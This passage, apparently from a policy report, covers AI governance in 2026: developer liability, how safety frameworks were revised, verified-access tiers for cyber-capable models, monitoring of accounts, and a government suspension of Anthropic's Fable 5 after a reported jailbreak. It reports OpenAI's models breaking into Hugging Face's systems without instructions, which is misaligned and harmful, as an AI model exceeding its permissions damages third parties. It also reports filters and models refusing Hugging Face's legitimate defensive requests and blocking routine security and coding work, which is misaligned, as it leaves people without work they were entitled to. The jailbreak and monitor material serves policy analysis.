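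Causation is harder to prove when a person directed the attack and the hospital had left a known flaw open. It should be easier when an AI agent acts on its own, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without instructions, so a similar break-in would fit that description. The mail-server attack probably would not, because the model did what its user asked.

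The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Still, its approach has an advantage over fines because damages grow with the harm. A company that expects to pay for a billion-dollar accident has much more reason to prevent it than one that expects a $1 million penalty. But no company can pay more than it owns, so the incentive weakens for the largest disasters.

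Insurance could help with both problems. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year, and an insurer would charge more than that. If better monitoring halved the chance, the expected loss would fall by $500,000 a year, and an insurer that could verify the improvement might lower the premium. But nobody knows the real probability. Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate it, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so some businesses' ordinary liability policies may not cover it.

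### How the promises have held up

The best-documented departures from a safety framework were reported by the company responsible for them. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic listed four. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy, and it left out some basic elicitation techniques. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the promised safety margin, a sixfold buffer in computing power between the model tested and the danger level.

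Anthropic judged, plausibly, that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It started tracking the missing techniques, but it dealt with the other three at least partly by changing the policy. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and made the buffer a goal rather than a requirement because nobody could yet measure it reliably. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to withstand, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model.

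The research threshold has followed a similar course. The revision that ruled out the awkward case took effect on 8 July 2026, and the risk report published in August covers the models in use on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted report and other confidential data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside review ought to bring such disagreements into the open, but this one came almost four months after the date it concerns. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

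The clearest sign that a company will slow down without a binding rule came later that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He says that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay follows the old principle of taking no further step without better protection, but Anthropic chose the standard itself that autumn and can also decide when it has met it.

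Two resignations suggest that some insiders don't think such decisions are enough. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives in posts that reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The most prominent reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also considered current models low-risk. This fits with the August risk report, which assesses existing models, whereas Coxon's warning is mostly about where the technology is heading.

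David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, was the main drafter of the Preparedness Framework's second version and had led the writing of 12 launch safety reports, according to 程 (2026) in *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开*. In the resignation essay, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, Robinson blames OpenAI's method of releasing models, finding problems and then repairing them, rather than a missing rule. Robinson writes that this method "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as the models improve. Robinson wants AI companies to operate with the care of nuclear plants, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

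Neither resignation proves that a company broke its framework. Robinson's criticism is still hard to dismiss, because Robinson knew exactly what the rules required. A framework sets the conditions for a launch but not how many launches the same reviewers must handle. OpenAI published three of its four GPT-6 system cards and addenda in the weeks after Robinson left.

### Should lawmakers fix the thresholds?

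Critics of self-written rules can point out that Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026. A company can rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient, and Anthropic's policy allows it to publish the new text on the day it takes effect. The board must approve each change and consult the trust, but neither has to consult outsiders.

Anthropic's history also supports the usual reply that detailed laws age badly. If a legislature had enacted the 2023 policy word for word, developers would still have to keep a sixfold safety buffer that nobody knows how to measure, and they would be rushing their tests to meet a three-month deadline. Some later revisions also made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

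However, that reply works much better for technical details than for procedure. Lawmakers could let developers set the thresholds but require 60 days' notice before a developer weakens one, and keep the old threshold in force for any model already in testing. Such a rule would not go out of date with each new model, and it would have kept the July revision out of the August risk report. It would not help with a protection as loosely worded as "sufficiently minimize", because somebody outside the company would still have to decide how much is sufficient.

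Statutes can also change quickly, at least when politicians are frightened. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

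## Access rules set by developers: staged release, verified users and account enforcement

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can limit access to its own staff, a few partners, or users who have verified their identity, instead of withholding it entirely. It can also give these groups abilities that the public does not get. The safety framework sets out which test results call for restrictions, and access rules set out whom the restrictions apply to.

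### From internal use to open weights

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model through a controlled interface without handing over the model itself, so that the developer can still limit what they do with it. Shevlane named this approach "structured access". In 2023 Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient with six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Keeping a model closed concentrates power in the developer, but the developer of an open model gives up control over misuse. Solaiman had earlier worked on OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model that came out in four sizes over nine months of 2019. The delay gave researchers time to look for misuse, but OpenAI could not have recalled any version once people had downloaded it.

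| Release option | Safeguards still possible | What the developer can log | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Isolated networks, limits on which staff have access, monitors that can stop a run | Everything | Yes, unless someone steals the parameters |
| Selected partners | Contracts, security requirements, filters set for each partner | Whatever the contract allows | Yes, but partners keep what they have already produced |
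| Verified users | Identity checks, looser filters for approved work, account monitoring | Requests linked to a known person or organisation | Yes, one user at a time |
| Public interface | Refusal training, standard filters, account bans | Requests linked to an account, whose owner may be unknown | Yes, at a cost to customers who depend on it |
| Open weights | Refusal training, which users can undo, and a licence | Nothing, once the model runs elsewhere | No |

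Developers also need safeguards for internal use, because a model can do harm without any outside user, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Before most of its staff could use GPT-6 Astra for coding, OpenAI encrypted the stored parameters, required the model to pass an alignment test and restricted its use for an initial period. Monitors alert a person who can stop the work.

When a model is open to the public, the developer may not know who is using it. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's service can send all its customers' requests through one account. OpenAI lets such companies label each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the rest. Users can also lose access to a hosted model suddenly. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a White House directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension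 Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

A developer can also share a model's results without sharing the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a list of flaws would still help an intruder who scanned somebody else's code.

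### Applying for trusted access

A five-person firm that tests its clients' networks by breaking into them with permission might want Claude to write exploits. It would seek access through the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which Anthropic reorganised into three tiers on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Limits |
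|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users |
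| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | Usually standard filters on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus models trained for cybersecurity | The strongest such model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

An administrator applies once for the whole firm. They give the firm's legal name, address and registration number, show a passport or other government photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie.

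Next, the firm describes its work and provides supporting evidence. A small firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it registered at least a year ago, publishes information about its services, has two certified testers, and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. The firm must also declare that it meets certain security requirements, such as background checks on staff and company-controlled devices, but Anthropic does not ask for evidence of this.

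Anthropic aims to review applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. For a firm whose whole business is testing clients' networks, the first approval covers only the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to test clients' networks, and it may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

The administrator then switches on access for named members of the testing team. If the firm exceeds its limit of 75 users, everyone loses access until it is back within the limit. With access on, Claude will write exploits for authorised tests. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails) and mass destruction of data in every tier, and its biology filters don't change.

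Anthropic normally keeps the firm's prompts and the model's replies to check for misuse. If it sees activity that breaks its policies, it may limit or withdraw the firm's access "at any time in our sole discretion". Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

OpenAI puts more weight on account security for individuals. Before the identity check begins, an applicant for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is present. A large contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, somebody must still enable the looser filters.

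### Project Glasswing

Six months before that reorganisation, only about 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use.

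Early access was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything similar. In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By then, checking, reporting and repairing flaws took longer than finding them. This limits what early access can achieve, because a known flaw remains dangerous until users install the repair.

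In early June, Anthropic invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the public still had to wait because, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer had safeguards that were both strong enough to stop cyber misuse and precise enough to allow useful work. Fable 5, the public version released on 9 June, had strong filters that also blocked some legitimate security work. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members to Specialized Access and opened Defense Access, which included Mythos, to individuals.

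### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed in August that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity and that the company was slowing the release. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find a way in. The experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into one version after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

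OpenAI said it was cautious because criminals might use Astra to attack critical systems and because Astra might attack something without instructions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and it delayed the release while it tested new protections. These include a monitor that follows the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, although on some connections it can only send an alert.

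OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies it declined to name from its trusted-access programme, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that the general release began on 3 September with a limited set of Daybreak organisations, and that paying subscribers and outside developers were to follow within days.

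In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit as proof that a flaw is real when the standard filters were on, and 92% with Daybreak Blue's looser filters. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run on their own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. The requests in these tests were made openly, so the figures do not measure how well the filters resist jailbreaks.

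OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. At the end of November, nearly three months after Astra's release, it still offered the looser filters only to organisations approved for Daybreak Red. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher with Daybreak Blue had the same filters on Astra as any other subscriber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95% of the advanced requests, while the general model it was built on completed 2% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these tiers. According to Forlini, it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. So far, the restrictions seem to have worked against that interest too, because the delay and the strict filters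 kept paying customers waiting.

### Why it helps to know the user

Verification also makes monitoring more effective, because it helps reviewers tell attackers from people whose legitimate work looks like an attack.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Only 99 of its roughly 10,100 flags, about 1%, are correct. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers would spend nearly 1,700 hours finding 99 harmful requests.

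Reviewers could save most of that time by grouping the flags by account, provided that only attackers set off several. Suppose half a million accounts send 20 requests each, and all the harmful requests come from five accounts. Each attacker sets off about 20 flags, and an ordinary user almost never sets off three, so reviewers could look only at accounts with three or more flags.

Security professionals often set off flags. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to professionals and the monitor flags 10% of their requests. The chances that such an account has zero, one or two flags are about 12.2%, 27.0% and 28.5%, which leaves a 32.3% chance of three or more. About 323 professionals would join the five attackers on the reviewers' list. If all 1,000 professionals verify themselves, reviewers can deal with them separately.

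| What reviewers examine | Harmful | Innocent | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 99 flags | About 10,000 flags | 1% |
| Every account with three or more flags | 5 accounts | About 323 accounts | 1.5% |
| Unverified accounts with three or more flags | 5 accounts | Fewer than 1 account, on average | Over 90% |

Real programmes will do worse than this because some professionals won't apply and some attackers will spread their requests over many accounts. An attacker who gets verified is also harder to find than before, because they are one of more than 300 verified users who keep setting off flags. The developer has to compare these users' work with its stated purpose. If the five-person firm starts attacking a hospital's mail server, Anthropic can ask which client authorised it, which would be pointless with an anonymous subscriber.

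Developers can respond to a suspicious account in steps. OpenAI may watch it more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to cyber or biology abilities, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra's training lets OpenAI make the model itself refuse more requests when a user might be high-risk. OpenAI may also prompt the user to apply for trusted access. This is sensible in ambiguous cases, because an honest administrator can clear up the doubt by applying and loses much less than they would if banned.

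### Who gets turned away

Strict filters can also block defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models to help fight the attack, according to Forlini. They refused, and it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications within two days, but even that is too long for a company already under attack, so defenders need to apply in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users still run into some mistaken blocks.

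Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI also admits that limiting Astra will stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI argues that without adequate safeguards, the same abilities would make attackers more effective. This is a reasonable argument for delay, but it weakens once attackers have other capable models, because the filters then mostly slow down people who obey the rules.

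Access is also unequal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Large companies with well-known security teams could make the strongest case. A small town's water company may need the help more but have no security team. Products that deliver only repairs or alerts are probably its best option, provided it has someone to install the repairs. OpenAI is also restricting access in countries it considers high-risk, which can put researchers there at a disadvantage.

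Identity checks can exclude honest people who lack the right documents and admit criminals who steal or borrow an approved identity. OpenAI's plans for handling misuse of Astra cover compromised accounts of trusted users. Security keys help against a thief who has only a password. Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the codes that let software log in, for Defense Access. These keys already expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting them on 15 December. None of these measures would stop a certified tester at a real firm who sells exploits outside work. Even after verifying the tester's identity, the developer has to judge from the tester's requests what the exploits are for.

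### Keeping the logs

A developer can compare requests over time only if it keeps them. Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the developer discards prompts and replies after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, and began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The 30-day period is a compromise, because someone who spreads an attack over several months can still escape notice.

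By default, no Anthropic employee can read the data the company keeps under this rule. A few approved reviewers can read it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags the content, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Some customers wanted stronger assurance. On 10 June, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft, concerned about customer data and confidential information, was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new terms. According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft continued to offer Fable 5 to its own customers, and Anthropic could keep flagged prompts for up to two years.

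Both developers have since looked for ways to detect misuse without holding readable data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing in August. The system looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, while the data stays on the customer's systems or is encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's system stores the data in the customer's cloud account and sends warnings to the customer, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

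Sending the warning to the customer works well when an employee is misusing the model or someone has stolen an account, because the customer wants to stop the misuse and knows its own staff, but it works badly when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's approach handles that case better because OpenAI receives the signal, though without the text it may struggle to tell a real attack from an authorised test. Verification makes either system safer because the developer checks who the customer is before giving up the ability to read its requests.

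### What a licence can do for an open-weight model

None of these controls works once a developer has published a model's parameters. The developer can still attach a licence, which sets the legal terms for copying and using the model, and an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, contain no such list. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes a use policy, but most of the popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied had no such policy.

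These documents influence people who have something to lose by breaking them. A hospital's lawyers will read the terms before the hospital installs the model. A hosting platform can remove a modified copy that violates the terms, and the developer can sue a company that openly ignores them. An intruder who is already breaking the law has little reason to worry about breaking a licence, and the developer has no logs that would reveal the violation. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said its policy forbade this, but it could not take the model back.

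The developer therefore has to make its important decisions before publication. It can test the model with its refusals removed, since users will be able to remove them, and keep the model closed if it proves too dangerous. It can also first offer the model through its own service for a few months and watch for misuse while it can still switch the model off.

Withholding one company's model only delays public access to its capabilities if others publish similar models. If the seven-month gap that AISI measured on one cyber range also applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, anyone could download a comparable model by about November. One test range is weak evidence for a date, but defenders with early access would be unwise to count on much more time to repair the flaws they found.

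## Government review and suspension of access

Under the rules described so far, the developer decides who may use its model. A government can overrule that decision in four main ways.

| Power | What the government does | When it acts | Can it keep a model from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Tests a model that the developer chooses to share | Before release | No |
| Licensing | Requires the developer to get approval for each model | Before release | Yes |
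| Export control | Forbids the developer to supply the model to foreign countries or foreign citizens | Before or after release | In part, or completely if the developer can't tell its users apart |
| Suspension or recall order | Orders the developer to switch off or withdraw a model | After release | Yes, for models the developer hosts |

In June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary testing scheme. Ten days later, it used export controls to cut off users' access to a model. Government powers to review models and suspend access cannot retrieve an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

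### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests measure only cyber skills, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

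A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

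A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order also gives the government no power to stop a release. If government testers conclude on day 29 that a model is dangerous, they can ask the developer to wait, but they need some other law to compel it.

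### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, before the voluntary framework existed. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with different filters. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

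Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, then found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

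At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

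On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained suspended, although it was the same model with stronger filters. Officials could vet the organisations that would use Mythos 5, but not the members of the public who would use Fable 5.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. There were roughly 20 such customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI called this a temporary step and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

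The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### How an order about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country can also count as an export, called a deemed export. The directive therefore applied to a French engineer in Boston as well as to a customer in Paris. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses quickly, but an address shows only a device's rough location, not its owner's citizenship.

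Business customers made the problem harder because Anthropic may know which company sent a request without knowing who typed it. Many companies build a model into their own software, which sends requests to the developer automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which advises such companies, warns that foreign employees or contractors may be using a controlled model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents.

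The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by switching Fable 5 off for everyone. A hasty check would still have broken the directive on a large scale. If the model had 100 million users, half of them foreign citizens, and the check wrongly cleared 1% of the foreign citizens, Anthropic would have given 500,000 people prohibited access.

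Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a German hospital's security staff lost access. According to Greenberg Traurig, the government's action was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Transformer objected in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that export law was not designed for this purpose. The government probably chose it because it already existed and could take effect the same evening.

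### The filter that ended the suspension

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it does, Fable 5 notifies the user, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

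The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government suspended access to a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly, and the 18-day suspension led to a fix for one gap.

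Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* makes the main criticism of the repair, that the classifier detects a request but leaves the model's ability intact, so someone who finds a different technique can still reach it. The 99% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind it or how much the testers varied them. Even if every attack failed, a tester would need about 300 independent attempts to support a claim of 99%.

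The repair made the service less convenient for ordinary users, because the new classifier wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's filters already blocked many harmless requests by design, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless tasks. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, but even a small increase would interrupt many people on such a popular service.

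When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may well be useful, but they have little to do with the reported flaw. In its account, Anthropic mentions no test that Fable 5 had to pass before returning.

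### Was the order justified?

Bove reports that the administration feared hostile actors would jailbreak the models. Anthropic had supplied much of the evidence for taking that fear seriously. In April it had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of that model's hacking skills, and Fable 5 is built on a model of the same class. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A reported flaw in them therefore deserved urgent attention, because someone could be harmed while officials waited for proof that it was serious.

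Anthropic replied that the gap in the safeguards gave users no new capability. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the single exploit demonstration. AsiaOne reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had seen an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

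This is strong evidence that the report's findings did not justify removing Fable 5, since anyone who wanted the same help could get it elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have achieved against harder targets, because a task that every model can do does not distinguish strong models from weak ones. For the same reason, Tom's Hardware is wrong to treat the comparison as evidence that Anthropic oversold the abilities of Mythos-class models.

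Anthropic also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. By that argument, the mere existence of a jailbreak can't justify suspension, but a serious one still could. Similarly, regulators ground aircraft with particular defects even though no manufacturer can build a perfectly safe aircraft.

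The lack of published reasons made the order harder to defend. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Transformer wrote that, given this history, it was hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the government disliked. Even a short written finding from CAISI would have helped answer that suspicion.

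### What evidence should start and end a suspension

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. Its four criteria can also help judge when a suspension is warranted. The third column applies them to Amazon's report, and the fourth describes an invented case in which suspension would be easy to defend.

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's report | A strong case for suspension |
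|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available? | Weaker models did the same | No other available model can do it |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it unlock? | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Many kinds, against many targets |
| Ease of use | How much skill and how many tries does an attack need? | Anthropic published no score | It works on the first or second try |
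| Discoverability | How easily can others obtain the technique? | Anthropic published no score | It is circulating online |

Capability gain should probably count most, because suspending a model achieves little if attackers can switch to another. But the developer should not score the gain. CAISI could repeat a reported jailbreak and then try the same tasks on other public models. This need not take long, since Anthropic had checked at least one rival model by the evening it received the directive.

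Anthropic's example of the most severe class of jailbreak is one that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. A government that waited for this before suspending access would act too late, though it is a sensible trigger for an emergency repair. A law could instead allow a suspension of perhaps three days after a credible report, which would lapse unless government testers confirmed that the jailbreak gives attackers something new.

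Officials should also have to consider measures short of suspension. In June, for example, Anthropic could have sent every security-related request to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. This crude rule would have annoyed programmers, but it would probably have been harder to evade than a precise one, and people using Fable 5 for letters and spreadsheets would have kept their access.

A suspension order should state the conditions for lifting it. Independent testers should have to attack the repaired safeguards with the original technique and new variants, and find nothing above an agreed level of severity. A requirement that no jailbreaks remain would be impossible to meet. The testers should also report how many ordinary requests the repair blocks, because an official held responsible only for missed attacks has little reason to care about false alarms.

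### A voluntary framework that nobody has published

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, the White House had already asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's AISI.

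Classifying the cyber tests makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. That reason doesn't apply to basic procedure, such as which models need a review and what happens if one does badly. In September, a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview, so their largest competitors could prepare for rules that open-source developers had not read.

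*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The order lets developers refuse a review, but they have all seen the government cut off users' access to Fable 5 with a letter sent on a Friday afternoon. Two weeks later, OpenAI let officials approve its customers. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

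The administration has since added an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Like the framework, the accord is nonbinding. On 3 December, the two sides set deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

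### Proposals for a legal power to block

In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Three proposals before Congress would create such a power, and the EU already has one.

| Proposal or law | Is approval needed before release? | Who tests | Power to block or withdraw | Status in early December 2026 |
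|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models | House proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verification organisations | A model without approval cannot be released | Senate bill, not law |
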